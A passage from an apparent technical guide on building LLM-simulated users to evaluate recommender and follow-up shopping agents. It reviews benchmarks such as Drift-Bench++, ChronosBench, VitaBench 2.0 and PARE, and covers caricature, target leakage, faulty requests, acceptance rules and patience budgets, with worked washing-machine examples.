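In the first 20 runs with each profile, the agent asks one open question and then offers a suitable bicycle. In another 20, it keeps offering bicycles that weigh 14 kilograms.

| Invented results | Ana | Karl | Impatient Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the suitable bicycle | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
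| Accepts a 14-kilogram bicycle | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Conditions revealed after the first question, on average | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Unsuitable offers before leaving, on average | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.0 |

The two versions of Ana differ in disclosure and patience, as intended, and accept the same bicycles. Karl should match the first Ana in every row, because only his biography and wording are different. But he refuses a suitable bicycle three times, saying that small wheels would be dangerous at his age, although the script contains no condition about wheels. If he and the first Ana had the same acceptance rate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time, so the count alone proves little, but the transcripts show the language model adding a condition that it associates with being 67. The profile's author can remove the age or state that only the listed conditions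 justify a refusal.

### Stereotypes and lack of variety

Karl's dangerous wheels are an example of caricature, and a richer profile gives a model more opportunities for it. In *SimInter*, Shahabi, Roshandel and colleagues (2026) looked for such inventions systematically. They started with ReDial, a collection of conversations in which crowdworkers recommended films to each other, and calculated statistics for each user, such as favourite genres and how often the user rejected a suggestion. One language model then played the user while another interviewed it about films.

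A third model checks each answer against the user's history. In 300 interviews it raised 676 flags: 372 for caricature, 173 for contradicting the user's history and 131 for fabrication. One simulated user said it disliked *The Hangover* and *Superbad* because they were loud and obnoxious. The user's record included the dislike but no reason for it, and the same user enjoyed similarly broad comedies.

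After the pipeline had removed 196 problematic answers, another model extracted attributes such as pickiness and decision-making style. Three people checked 105 of the resulting claims, with access to evidence that included the synthetic interviews. By majority vote, 94.3% of the claims had at least partial support, but only 41.0% had full support. Claims about decision-making style did worst, with the checkers rating them unsupported or contradicted in 21.4% of judgements. Drift-Bench++ uses the same five decision-making styles. They work well as settings for a stress test, but a developer should be wary of inferring a particular customer's style from a few conversations.

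The interviews did make the users' requests more varied in one respect. The researchers compared SimInter with profiles that contained only the statistics, and with CSHI, an earlier simulator that steers each conversation towards a target film. Each simulated the same 100 users in four conversations. The measure was entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of a user's comments that concern aspect $i$, such as pacing or acting. It rises when a user discusses more aspects and divides her comments more evenly among them. The same formula applies to the films she mentions.

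| Simulator | Entropy of aspects | Entropy of films |
|---|---|---|
| SimInter | 1.619 | 2.034 |
| Statistics only | 0.859 | 2.409 |
| CSHI | 0.194 | 1.454 |

An entropy of 1.619 is about what five equally common aspects would produce. Among statistics-only users, 41% had an entropy of zero, compared with 5% of SimInter's users. But SimInter's users concentrated on fewer films and tended to repeat words from their profiles. One asked for something "relentless" in three of four conversations. CSHI's low scores are partly due to its target films. Shahabi and colleagues did not test whether a model could infer the same attributes without an interview, so the gain may not come from the interview.

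Random sampling is another way to get variety. In RecUserSim, a program draws each profile's attributes at random from preset lists, and a language model then repairs contradictions, such as a user who dislikes spicy food but prefers Sichuan cuisine. Chen and colleagues compared 500 dialogues per simulator and found that RecUserSim produced a more even mix of message lengths, formality and detail than two older simulators, iEvaLM and CSHI. iEvaLM tended to produce formal, detailed messages, and CSHI produced formal ones with little information. An even mix is useful for finding weak spots, but a shop's customers may not produce the same mix. The repair step can also make users more stereotypical, because some people avoid chillies but love the milder Sichuan dishes.

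A simulated user can be recognisable without being realistic. Zhang and colleagues asked two language models to identify a user's decision-making style from the first eight messages, and both were right well above the 20% of the time expected by chance. This confirms that the styles produce distinct behaviour, but a caricature would be even easier to recognise. An author can catch more faults in the profile by listing every reason the simulated user gives for a refusal and counting those that match no condition in the script.

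## The opening request and what the user holds back

An initial query that states only part of the user's need tests whether the agent can notice what is missing, ask for it, or infer it from the user's reaction to a poor offer. If a simulated shopper instead opens with her budget and the energy rating and warranty she wants, the agent can copy all three into a reminder without doing any of this.

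The detail the user holds back has to affect the agent's chance of choosing correctly. In one Drift-Bench++ task, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from a simulated web shop, the user wants black wide-leg jeans with a regular fit and tummy control, in size 3X-Large, for less than $20. Fourteen possible purchases meet all these conditions. Without the price limit, 25 do, so an agent that picks one at random without asking about price has a 56% chance of being right. If only one of the 25 cost less than $20, the chance would be 4%.

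For this reason, agents that never ask questions can do quite well. In tests using DeepSeek V4 Pro with incomplete and otherwise faulty requests, an agent that asked no questions scored 52.5% on average in the web shop, compared with 58.0% for the best of ten agents that could ask. In a simulated retail help desk, where a wrong detail changes a customer's order, the corresponding scores were 49.9% and 71.6%.

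### How much the user reveals, and when

ChronosBench leaves much of the choice of what to hold back to the language model. Shi and colleagues prompt the simulator to open with only some of the information in the initial query, assuming that real users are often unspecific at first. Dates are an exception. To avoid confusion, a flight request must include the full date, and a ticket request must include the month and year. In the dialogue about flying from Tokyo to Shenzhen, the first message gives the route, date, class and departure window, but no price limit.

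The prompt instructs the simulated user to reject the first offers and state her constraints as soon as those offers fall short, so the agent receives the missing conditions whether or not it asks. ChronosBench therefore tests whether an agent correctly records conditions that arrive late, but hardly tests whether it can discover them by asking. The prompt also has no rule for what the user should reveal if the agent asks about the budget before offering anything, so the simulator might reveal only the budget in one run and all her constraints in the next.

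*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulator much less to reveal. The benchmark has 819 tasks for 56 users, covering deliveries, local services and travel. The agent has to learn each user's preferences from records of earlier chats, searches and orders. GPT-4.1 plays the user without seeing those preferences. It makes vague requests, volunteers no details, and answers questions about taste with phrases such as "whatever" or "you decide".

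One user says only that they want to visit Kunming and need a ticket for Saturday. The checklist requires a high-speed train from Chengdu, so an agent that books a flight fails. The simulated user won't reveal this preference even if the agent asks "train or plane?", although a real traveller with a firm preference would presumably answer "train". Tasks like this one test memory, and the rule that the user withholds the preference when asked is unsuitable for testing whether an agent asks good questions.

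In other tasks in the benchmark, asking the user a question does help. In one, a user who drinks strong coffee in the morning but tolerates only low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon asks the agent to order a coffee for a meeting on the 26th. The agent knows these preferences but not the time of the meeting. If it asks, the simulator gives a prepared answer that the meeting is in the afternoon, so the right order is a low-caffeine coffee delivered to the user's workplace.

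Chen and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, some of them both with and without extended reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with the full history available, averaging 50.3% over four runs and completing 33.7% of tasks in all four. Tasks that required missing information were harder. The Claude models averaged 27.4% on them and 46.0% on personalisation tasks. The users' reticence explains only part of the low scores, since the Claude average was still just 51.2% when the researchers gave the models the true preferences.

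In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) use code to limit what the user's first message can reveal, rather than relying on the model to obey a prompt such as "don't reveal everything". A separate call to GPT-5.4 writes this message using only an abstract reason for contacting the agent and a few details that are safe to mention. The model receives the user's background and most facts about the task only when it writes later replies, so the first message can't contain them.

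The benchmark also hides each user's lasting preferences, such as avoiding crowded or loud events, which the current task doesn't require but a later one will. These preferences aren't even in the simulator's prompt. When the agent writes to the user, one model judges whether the message asks about a lasting preference, and a second compares the question with the user's list. If the question matches an entry, the program inserts the stored answer into the user's reply. Otherwise the user has no strong preference and leaves the matter to the agent. In the later task the user is offline, and the agent must act on what it has learned.

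Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.6-Plus, MiniMax M2.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 20 users with 284 such preferences. Without special instructions, the agents got 15.0% to 23.7% of the later tasks right. When the researchers supplied the relevant preference, the agents got 82.5% to 96.7% right. Each model's gap between the two conditions was 62.1 to 76.6 percentage points. Encouraging agents to ask, or requiring one question per session, closed at most 15.5% of that gap.

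The gap measures the value of lasting preferences that the agents mostly never asked about, not the effect of keeping task facts out of the opening message. The starting scores are low partly because the researchers kept only later tasks that an agent without the preference would probably get wrong. The earlier sessions also gave few clues about what to ask, so a human assistant might have struggled too. When seven of the models did ask roughly one question per session, only 6.0% to 10.4% of their questions matched a preference on the list.

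Drift-Bench++ has a more useful rule for an agent that follows up on a request. The user answers relevant questions, but each question uses up two points of patience from a standard budget of ten, and each rejected offer uses up four. Rejected offers therefore use up patience too quickly for an agent to learn the conditions by making one bad offer after another, as it can in ChronosBench. Two further rules keep the task solvable with evasive users. The user must answer if the agent asks about the same condition twice in a row or four times in total, and volunteers a condition after three consecutive questions that match none. Without such rules, a test can measure whether the agent was lucky enough to get an answer.

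### Requests that are wrong or unclear

A user can also say something misleading. Drift-Bench++ divides faulty requests into four families with 11 specific types. The table applies these families to the jeans example. The wording about the budget comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the other examples are invented.

| Fault | What the user says | What follows from the literal request |
|---|---|---|
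| Intention: the goal is unclear | "My black wide-leg jeans just tore. They were 3X-Large, regular fit, with tummy control, and cost under $20." | The same 14 purchases, if the agent realises that she wants a new pair |
| Premise: the request rests on a false belief | "My last pair was grey, and I want that colour again." The last pair was black, and she wants black. | Different purchases |
| Parameter: a necessary detail is missing | She asks for "options that fit my budget" without giving the limit. | 25 purchases instead of 14 |
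| Expression: the wording has several meanings | "I need them in regular." She means the fit, but it could be the leg length. | Two sets of purchases, one of them correct |

The agent should infer the unclear goal and ask about the missing limit. The false belief is the easiest to miss, because the request looks complete and the agent has no obvious reason to ask. The test author has to give the agent a way to discover the error, such as an order history that shows the black pair.

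### Checking that the fault is really there

A language model that receives the instruction to write an ambiguous request may write a perfectly clear one. It may also add a second fault by accident. Zhang and colleagues therefore check each request in three steps:

1. Two models from different families, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash, compare the request with the user's true conditions. Each describes the difference as a structured edit, such as "price limit withheld". The request passes only if both find the same edit.
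2. A program checks the text. Values that the user should state must appear in it, and values that she should withhold must not. For the jeans, "$20" must be gone while the size and the other conditions remain.
3. The program applies the edit to the true conditions and executes both versions in the simulated shop. A withheld condition must change the result, normally by admitting more purchases. A false belief must lead to a different result, and an unclear goal must leave it unchanged.

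The jeans request passed because both judges noticed that the price limit was missing, the text no longer contained it, and the number of valid purchases rose from 14 to 25. Across the benchmark, the check rejected 31% of requests in the web shop, 47% in retail service and 48% in airline service. Without this check, a third or more of the faults in a test could easily be absent, mislabelled or harmless.

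The third step still depends on the judges, because the program executes the edit they reported. If both misread the request in the same way, the program will execute the wrong edit. The text check catches some of these errors, but it is better at finding a missing number than a misunderstood phrase. The method also requires a shop that a program can search by exact conditions, so it won't work with the product lists in ChronosBench, which are written in prose. A verified fault may also be one that people rarely commit, although Zhang and colleagues found all four families in the logs of a deployed agent.

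### When the simulator gives the answer away

Target leakage is the opposite failure, in which the simulated user reveals the item the agent should find. It is a particular risk in hidden-target tests of recommenders, where the simulator's instructions may contain the target. Suppose the target is *The Matrix*. The agent asks the user what she feels like watching, and she says she would love something like *The Matrix*. The agent then repeats the title and gets full marks without having learned anything about her taste.

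Recommender researchers began to doubt language models as simulated users early on. Zhu, Huang and Sang analysed their limitations in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?* (2024) and proposed a more controllable simulator, CSHI, in the same year. *Snippet-based Conversational Recommender System* (2024) instructed its simulated user to "avoid answer leakage" and not to add information beyond the topic of the question. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* still lists data leakage among the main weaknesses of current simulators, but uses the term for a related fault, in which the simulated user recites items from her profile history word for word.

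A program can search each message for the target's name, but it won't catch a user who asks for "the film where Keanu Reeves takes the red pill". How much a user can describe without revealing the target depends on the number of alternatives. *Re²A* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies recommenders that share a view of a shop with the customer, in scenes that contain 19.7 objects on average. Five well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of 20 objects. "The red one on the left", a normal thing for a customer to say, may identify the object immediately. In a catalogue of a million products, the same description would reveal almost nothing.

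A recommender can also receive the correct answer through its own input instead of from the user. The part of Re²A that writes the replies receives the correct item during training. At test time, the researchers replace that item with the one the system has chosen, to prevent this leak.

The surest way to stop a simulator from leaking hidden information is to leave that information out of its prompt, as VitaBench 2.0 does with preferences. But if the prompt omits the user's dislike of flying, the simulator can't object to a flight. It accepts any offer that meets the conditions stated in the request and rejects others without giving a reason, so the benchmark needs a separate evaluator with a checklist to detect offers that conflict with the hidden preferences. In a test of follow-up agents, where the user's objections are part of the task, ordinary code can store the conditions and pass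 them to the language model one at a time, as in Drift-Bench++. There, the model that matches a question to a condition sees the condition's type but not its value.

### One request in three versions

The washing-machine record can serve as the basis for three tests. The buyer's true conditions remain a price of at most 2,500 yuan, an energy rating of A or better and a warranty of at least two years. Only her opening message changes:

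- **Full:** "I need a compact washing machine for at most 2,500 yuan, rated A or better, with at least a two-year warranty. Is there anything suitable?"
- **Partial:** "I need a compact, energy-efficient washing machine for a small apartment. Can you recommend one?"
- **Mistaken:** "Can you tell me when the CompactClean costs 2,500 yuan or less? It already has the two-year warranty I need."

The full version is the baseline. None of the four machines qualifies on 15 August, so the agent should set a reminder with all three conditions and return on 28 August, when the CompactClean qualifies. An agent that fails this version has a problem with monitoring or comparing products that asking better questions wouldn't fix.

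The partial version tests whether the agent learns the price limit and the warranty requirement before it sets the reminder. Three of the four machines already fit the literal request on 15 August, because they are rated A or better. An agent that watches only for an efficient machine will also write to her in the negative branch of 28 August, when two efficient machines are on sale for more than 3,000 yuan. The user should reveal one condition per relevant question, rather than all of them after the first poor offer, so that this version tests the agent's questioning.

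The mistaken version tests whether the agent checks what the user believes. The product list shows that the CompactClean has only a one-year warranty on 15 August, so the agent should correct her and watch for both the price and the warranty. The negative branch has to include the CompactClean at 2,450 yuan with its old warranty, so that an agent that believed her will send an offer she has to refuse instead of staying silent.

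## Constraints, rejection reasons and acceptance

In a ChronosBench script, the rejection reason makes the washing-machine buyer turn down all four machines on 15 August. It also gives the agent the conditions for its reminder: her limit of 2,500 yuan, the energy rating and the warranty. On 28 August, the simulator needs the same conditions to decide whether she accepts the follow-up.

A user can refuse an offer for a good reason without giving the agent enough information to set a reminder. If the agent offers the UltraWash Mini for 3,200 yuan and the user replies that it's too expensive, the agent can't tell whether to message her when the price drops to 3,000 yuan or wait for 2,500. She also has no reason to mention the warranty, because her only objection to this machine is the price. The agent may then offer the TinyWash, which is within her budget, and learn about her other two conditions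 only when she refuses again. ChronosBench avoids this by prompting the simulated user to state her constraints as soon as the first offers fall short. Few real shoppers would be so thorough, but this gives the agent a fair chance to set the right reminder.

### Refusals with and without a reason

The simulated user in Chen and colleagues' VitaBench 2.0 rejects unsuitable offers without saying why. If the agent picks a train on the wrong day, it has to reread the request to find the mistake.

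When a simulated user explains a refusal, the agent has to record her conditions and compare later products with them. If she gives no explanation, it has to work out what went wrong, which is feasible when she has already stated the condition but much harder when she hasn't. Suppose a buyer refuses a machine without comment, and the agent suspects its price, energy rating, warranty, size or after-sales support. Any combination of these five could be the reason, so there are 31 possible explanations. The sensible next step is to ask her, so unexplained refusals mainly test whether a follow-up agent asks or guesses.

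The checklist in VitaBench 2.0 also overrides any compromise the simulated user makes during the conversation, such as agreeing to fewer items or a later delivery. This prevents a simulator that accepts compromises too easily from inflating the score.

### Hard limits and preferences

A hard limit is a condition that no other advantage can outweigh. If a washing machine is too wide for the gap in the kitchen, the buyer will reject it however cheap it is. Buyers can trade other conditions against each other, and might well pay 50 yuan more for two extra years of warranty.

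ChronosBench's answer key treats all stated conditions as hard limits, which can be unfair to the agent. The designer's limit is 3,800 yuan, so the agent is supposed to stay silent when the monitor costs 3,900 yuan, though many buyers would be glad to hear about a monitor only 100 yuan over their limit. A test author can make clear that the limit is firm by having the user say that she cannot pay more than 3,800 yuan under any circumstances.

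Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems*, model both kinds of condition. Their simulated shopper, Hesitator, first drops every product that breaks a hard limit. It then gives each remaining product *i* a utility, which is a weighted sum of the product's scores on its attributes:

$$u_i = \sum_j w_j\, a_{ij}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the score the language model gives product *i* on attribute *j*, and $w_j$ is the attribute's importance to the user. The best product has to reach a threshold of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on how picky the user is.

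As an invented example, suppose the weights are 0.5 for price, 0.3 for efficiency and 0.2 for warranty. A machine that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on these has a utility of 0.77, and only the least picky user accepts it. If a longer warranty raises the last score to 0.8, the utility rises to 0.85 and the moderately picky user accepts it too.

As the paper describes it, the filter for hard limits runs only when the agent has offered more than three products. Follow-up agents usually offer one, so an excellent rating and warranty could make up for a price that the user cannot pay. Anyone who borrows this design should apply the filter to every offer.

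### Checking an offer against a list

Under the simplest decision rule, the simulated user accepts an offer if it meets every condition on a list and refuses it otherwise. If the record stores prices, ratings and warranties as separate values, ordinary code can apply the rule and give the same answer in every run. VitaBench 2.0 uses GPT-4.1 for the check, which can also apply conditions written in prose but may misread them.

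The rule is crude, since it treats a machine for 2,501 yuan the same as one for 5,000. But if the answer key consists of hard limits, the user's decisions should follow the same limits, and this rule is the best default. The alternatives are more realistic in some respects, but each makes the test results harder to interpret.

### Leaving the judgement to a strict model

In PARE, the simulated phone environment, the assistant proposes tasks that nobody has requested, so there is no list of conditions to check. Nathani and colleagues use a language model to decide whether to accept each proposal. They instruct it to consider whether the proposal matches what the user was trying to do, fits her recent actions, uses only the available apps and would help rather than interrupt. They also instruct it twice, in capital letters, to be extremely strict, and tell it to reject whenever it is unsure.

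The researchers ran seven assistants through the 143 scenarios four times each, with GPT-5-mini simulating the user and at most ten turns per run. The first results column shows the share of turns in which the assistant proposed something, the next two show what happened to the proposals, and the last shows how often the user's goal was met.

| Assistant | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Proposals set aside to gather context | Success |
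|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 18.3% | 42.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.8% | 78.2% | 17.8% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 23.4% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.5% | 71.2% | 15.1% | 35.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5% | 63.7% | 26.5% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.0% | 58.4% | 29.1% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 74.7% | 3.0% |

Acceptance and success measure different things. The user accepted nearly two thirds of Qwen's proposals, but Qwen often failed to carry them out. Results also varied a lot between runs. Claude succeeded in at least one of four runs in 60.8% of the scenarios, but in all four in only 18.2%.

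The user can also "gather context", a response that the prompt doesn't offer. She neither accepts nor rejects the proposal but keeps looking around the phone. This happens partly because she sees less than the assistant does. When an email arrives, the assistant gets the full text, while the user gets a notification with the sender, the subject and the first few words. If the assistant immediately proposes to schedule the meeting mentioned in the email, she may want to open the email first. Nathani and colleagues therefore treat a high rate of this response as a sign that the assistant makes proposals too early.

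The later outcomes support this reading for the better assistants. Between 62% and 80% of the proposals that the user set aside were still open when the turns ran out. She eventually accepted 29.8% of Claude's and rejected 4.6%, so she accepted about 87% of those she decided on. Claude had usually made the right proposal too soon. She accepted 10.1% of Gemma's and rejected 10.4%, which suggests that many of Gemma's proposals would have been wrong at any time.

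A test would not show this difference if the simulated user could only accept or reject. In a shopping test, the equivalent response is "I'll look at it tonight", and the script needs enough turns afterwards for the user to come back with an answer.

### Changing the model that plays the user

Strictness depends on the model as well as the prompt. Nathani and colleagues took 50 of the scenarios and ran four of the assistants with three different user models. Each cell gives the share of proposals accepted, followed by the success rate:

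| Assistant | GPT-5-mini as user | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as user | Qwen 3 4B as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.8% / 45.5% | 49.5% / 26.0% | 80.0% / 36.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% / 37.0% | 34.7% / 25.0% | 77.0% / 36.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% / 35.0% | 32.9% / 26.0% | 74.6% / 44.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 61.6% / 20.0% | 23.9% / 13.5% | 76.4% / 11.5% |

The simulated user accepted 79.8% of Claude's proposals when GPT-5-mini played the user and 49.5% when Claude did. An acceptance rate therefore means little unless the developer names the model that played the user.

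The paper concludes that the assistants ranked the same with all three users, but its figures contradict this. With the Qwen user, Gemini 3 Flash has the highest success rate, eight points ahead of Claude in second place. That lead is almost three times its standard error, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. With the GPT-5-mini user, Gemini comes third, more than ten points behind Claude, and with the Claude user, the top three are within a point of each other. The bottom two assistants on acceptance also swap places with the Qwen user, though the difference is well within the error. Among the assistants, Claude has the highest acceptance rate and Qwen has the lowest success rate with all three users.

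Nathani and colleagues also report no sign that models favour proposals from the same model, since Claude has the highest acceptance rate whichever model plays the user. But its lead over the next assistant is 14.8 points with the Claude user, compared with 9.1 with GPT-5-mini and 3.0 with Qwen, and the Qwen assistant avoids ranking last only with the Qwen user. A stricter user may be better at telling good proposals from bad ones, which would explain Claude's wider lead without any favouritism. Two same-model pairs are too few to settle the question. A developer who lets a model decide should repeat the test with a user model from another family and trust only the differences that appear in both tests.

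### Accepting, rejecting or putting off the decision

Shoppers often like a product and still don't buy it. Li and colleagues argue that language models rarely do this, because they can compare any number of products without tiring. Hesitator therefore makes a second decision after it has found a good enough product. It rates how demanding the choice is in four respects: the number of products, how hard they are to compare, the difficulty of the task (including time pressure) and how unsure the user is of her own preferences. It converts these ratings into a single number *d*, using figures from a 2015 meta-analysis by Chernev and colleagues of 99 experimental observations on choice overload. The probability of a purchase is

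$$P_{\text{accept}} = \sin^2\!\left(\arcsin\sqrt{P_{\text{base}}} - \frac{d}{2}\right)$$

With the paper's base probability of 0.5, this simplifies to (1 − sin *d*)/2. A neutral choice, with *d* = 0, leads to a purchase half the time. At *d* = 0.5 the probability falls to 26%, and at *d* = −0.5, an unusually easy choice, it rises to 74%. If the user doesn't buy, she puts off the decision and explains why.

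The researchers added this mechanism to three existing simulators and ran 40 shopping sessions for each setting. For electronics, as the choice became more demanding, the purchase rate of PersonaLens users rose from 60% to 70% without the mechanism but fell from 90% to 35% with it. The rate for RecUserSim with the mechanism fell from 67.5% to 22.5%.

The decline in purchases is less impressive than it looks, because two of the settings that the researchers changed, time pressure and uncertainty about preferences, feed directly into the formula for *d* and were bound to lower purchases. The number of recommended products stayed at three, although a large number of options is the classic cause of choice overload. The study also has no human shoppers who faced the same choices, so it shows that researchers can make a simulated user hesitate, but not that this simulated user hesitates as often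 as people do.

The third answer is useful for testing follow-up agents even if its frequency is uncertain. The agent should change its reminder after "no, I need a longer warranty", but after "not today, I'm too busy" it should keep the reminder and choose a better moment. Hesitator settles the outcome first, and a language model then writes the explanation. If the model makes up a reason such as "I was hoping for something cheaper", the agent will reasonably lower the price limit in its reminder and lose points for responding to what the simulated user said. The script should therefore supply the reason for a delay as well as the decision.

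### Choosing with a probability

Ryu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)*, use a standard rule from economics, the multinomial logit. Their simulated users choose films. Each film and each user has a list of 128 numbers that a program has learned from millions of ratings, and multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the film's utility $u_i$ for that user. When the system recommends a set *S*, the user picks film *i* with probability

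$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{u_j/T}}$$

The temperature *T* controls how erratic the user's choices are. At a low temperature, she nearly always takes the best option, and at a high one, she chooses almost at random. The set also contains an invisible "null item", which represents rejecting everything.

Suppose the agent offers three washing machines with invented utilities of 2 for the CompactClean, 1 for the UltraWash Mini and 0 for the TinyWash. Buying nothing has a utility of 1. At *T* = 1, the four exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 13.83. The probability of choosing the CompactClean is therefore 7.39/13.83, or 53.4%.

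| Choice | Utility | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompactClean | 2 | 77.6% | 53.4% | 38.7% |
| UltraWash Mini | 1 | 10.5% | 19.7% | 23.5% |
| TinyWash | 0 | 1.4% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Nothing | 1 | 10.5% | 19.7% | 23.5% |

At *T* = 1, the user buys the TinyWash 7.2% of the time, although it breaks two of her conditions. Filtering out machines that break a hard limit prevents this, but even if only the CompactClean remains, she refuses it 26.9% of the time, although it meets all her conditions. A test that counts acceptances would fail a faultless agent in those runs, so the score should depend on whether the offer met the conditions.

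The logit rule also rewards an agent for offering more products, because each additional product lowers the probability that the user buys nothing. If one machine is exactly as attractive as buying nothing, the user buys it half the time. If the agent offers ten such machines, she buys one of them ten times out of eleven. Hesitator's formula would normally have the opposite effect, since more options make the choice more demanding. An agent trained against the logit rule could learn to flood users with mediocre offers.

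Ryu and colleagues mainly wanted consistent conversations, and the rule has a clear advantage there because the same underlying tastes drive every choice and the language model only does the wording. A program first writes each choice as a stock sentence, and Gemini Ultra rephrases it. Human raters compared 600 of the rephrased conversations with the stock versions. They found the user's behaviour more consistent in the rephrased version in 67.9% of comparisons and in the stock version in 8.8%, even though both versions contain the same choices.

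This is probably because Gemini was instructed to add a brief reason for each choice. A user who had asked for something "less romantic" now added that she wasn't in the mood for love stories. Reasons make a person seem coherent, but these are guesses about a decision that came from a formula. They do little harm in a conversation about films, but in a test of follow-up agents, a plausible reason with no basis in the script can end up in a reminder.

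### Limited patience

Under any of these rules, an agent could keep making offers until one succeeds. Drift-Bench++ prevents this with a patience budget:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t - c(a_t)$$

Here $b_t$ is the patience left at turn *t*, and $c(a_t)$ is the patience the agent's action uses up. Other benchmarks subtract points from the agent's score for each question, so an agent can still ask twenty questions and get the right answer. In Drift-Bench++, an action that requires more patience than remains is unavailable, and the agent has to commit based on what it knows. Zhang and colleagues deduct more for a rejected offer than for a question, to discourage agents from committing too early.

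Suppose the washing-machine buyer starts with ten points of patience and loses two for each question and four for each rejected offer. She hides her three conditions and reveals one per question. Asking three questions uses six points and leaves four, enough for one rejected offer. An agent that opens with two unsuitable machines has two points left, enough for one question, so it learns only one condition unless she explains her refusals. If she starts with seven points, a single rejected offer leaves enough for only one question.

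The patience budget covers one conversation, whereas a follow-up agent may write to the same person for weeks. Anyone extending the budget to that case has to decide whether patience recovers between messages and how much an unwanted message reduces it. An unwanted message should probably reduce patience more than a bad offer the user asked for, because it interrupts her. In Drift-Bench++, dwindling patience can also make the user change her mind, so the budget affects what she wants as well as how long she stays.

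### Users who accept too much

*Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* cites earlier findings that language models simulating users accept most film suggestions regardless of their stated preferences, while real users reject nearly half.

Its own experiments suggest that the choice of model matters more than the prompt. When simulated users commented on films, every version of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a sentiment entropy of zero, meaning that all the comments had the same tone. Amazon reviewers had an entropy of 1.277. Llama 3.3 70B reached 1.363 with an ordinary prompt and 1.274 after automatic prompt tuning, which is close to the reviewers' figure, but most of the improvement came from changing the model. These GPT models are old, but PARE's results show that newer models still differ. The Qwen user accepted between 74.6% and 80.0% of proposals from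 every assistant, including the one that succeeded in only 11.5% of its runs.

The paper also introduces NegFeedback, a rating for the quality of refusals. The simulated user receives a profile and a film, along with the information that she doesn't like the recommendation. She has to turn it down, explain why and describe what she would prefer without naming a title. A language model then gives up to ten points for each of four qualities:

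- The refusal is clear.
- The reason is specific and fits the profile.
- The new request is informative and names no film.
- The tone suits the person.

The final score is the average of the four. A follow-up agent needs clear refusals with specific reasons, but the rating cannot detect a simulated user who accepts too often, because the prompt already specifies a refusal.

There is also little evidence that the rating works. Three graduate students scored ten refusals, and their scores correlated with each other at 0.52 on average. The language model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.484 (*p* = 0.156). With ten samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.85, so the true correlation could be strong or nonexistent. The authors acknowledge that ten samples are too few and plan to collect more than 100.

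A more basic problem is that the rating rewards detail, which a model can invent. One of the paper's users, Ms Garcia, likes classic action and detective series, psychological thrillers and nostalgia. The tuned prompt omits action and adds a taste for intelligent female leads and the look of the 1950s and 60s, neither of which is in her original profile. These changes may well make her refusals sound more convincing. But if she were shopping, the agent would add the invented tastes to its reminder and might ignore a product that suits her.

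An author with a list of conditions can test refusals more directly by using near misses. For VitaBench 2.0, Chen and colleagues ask their environment generator for at least five products per checklist item that fail on that item alone, to see whether the agent notices. The same idea works for testing the user. These four invented offers cover the washing-machine buyer's conditions:

| Offer | Correct reply |
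|---|---|
| 2,550 yuan, rating A, two-year warranty | Refuse because of the price |
| 2,450 yuan, rating B, two-year warranty | Refuse because of the energy rating |
| 2,450 yuan, rating A, one-year warranty | Refuse because of the warranty |
| 2,500 yuan, rating A, two-year warranty | Accept |

The author can run each offer 20 times and count wrong decisions and wrong reasons separately. If the simulated user refuses the first machine because its drum looks small, the decision is right but the reason is wrong, and the agent will look for a machine with a bigger drum.

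## Changing what the user wants partway through

A simulated user who applies her conditions reliably can also change them. In ChronosBench, a security-camera buyer waits nine days, then asks for two-way audio and smart detection that reduces false alarms, and raises her limit from $300 to $400. An agent that keeps the old reminder will miss the suitable set at $399 and recommend a $280 set that has no audio.

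### Revealing a condition or changing it

The buyer had also surprised the agent earlier, when she refused the first three sets and only then mentioned the $300 limit. But that limit had applied from the start, so she was revealing a condition. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, make the difference precise by describing what the user wants at turn *t* as

$$I_t = (f_t,\; C_t,\; C_t^{\text{rev}},\; y_t)$$

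Here $f_t$ is the task, $C_t$ is the set of conditions, $C_t^{\text{rev}}$ is the part of that set the user has revealed so far, and $y_t$ is the correct answer. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant in New York. If she adds that she is vegan, $C_t^{\text{rev}}$ grows but $C_t$ stays the same. If she decides she would rather eat in Brooklyn, $C_t$ itself changes. If she then wants to book a table, $f_t$ changes too, while the place and the cuisine carry over.

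A test should judge the agent's earlier offers differently depending on whether the user reveals an old condition or changes one. If she reveals an old condition, an earlier offer that breaks it was wrong when the agent made it, and a good question might have prevented it. If she changes a condition, the earlier offer may have been right at the time. The agent can't always tell which has happened, because "I also need two-way audio" could be either. The scenario's author has to know, and should record the turn at which each condition starts to apply.

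### Kinds of change

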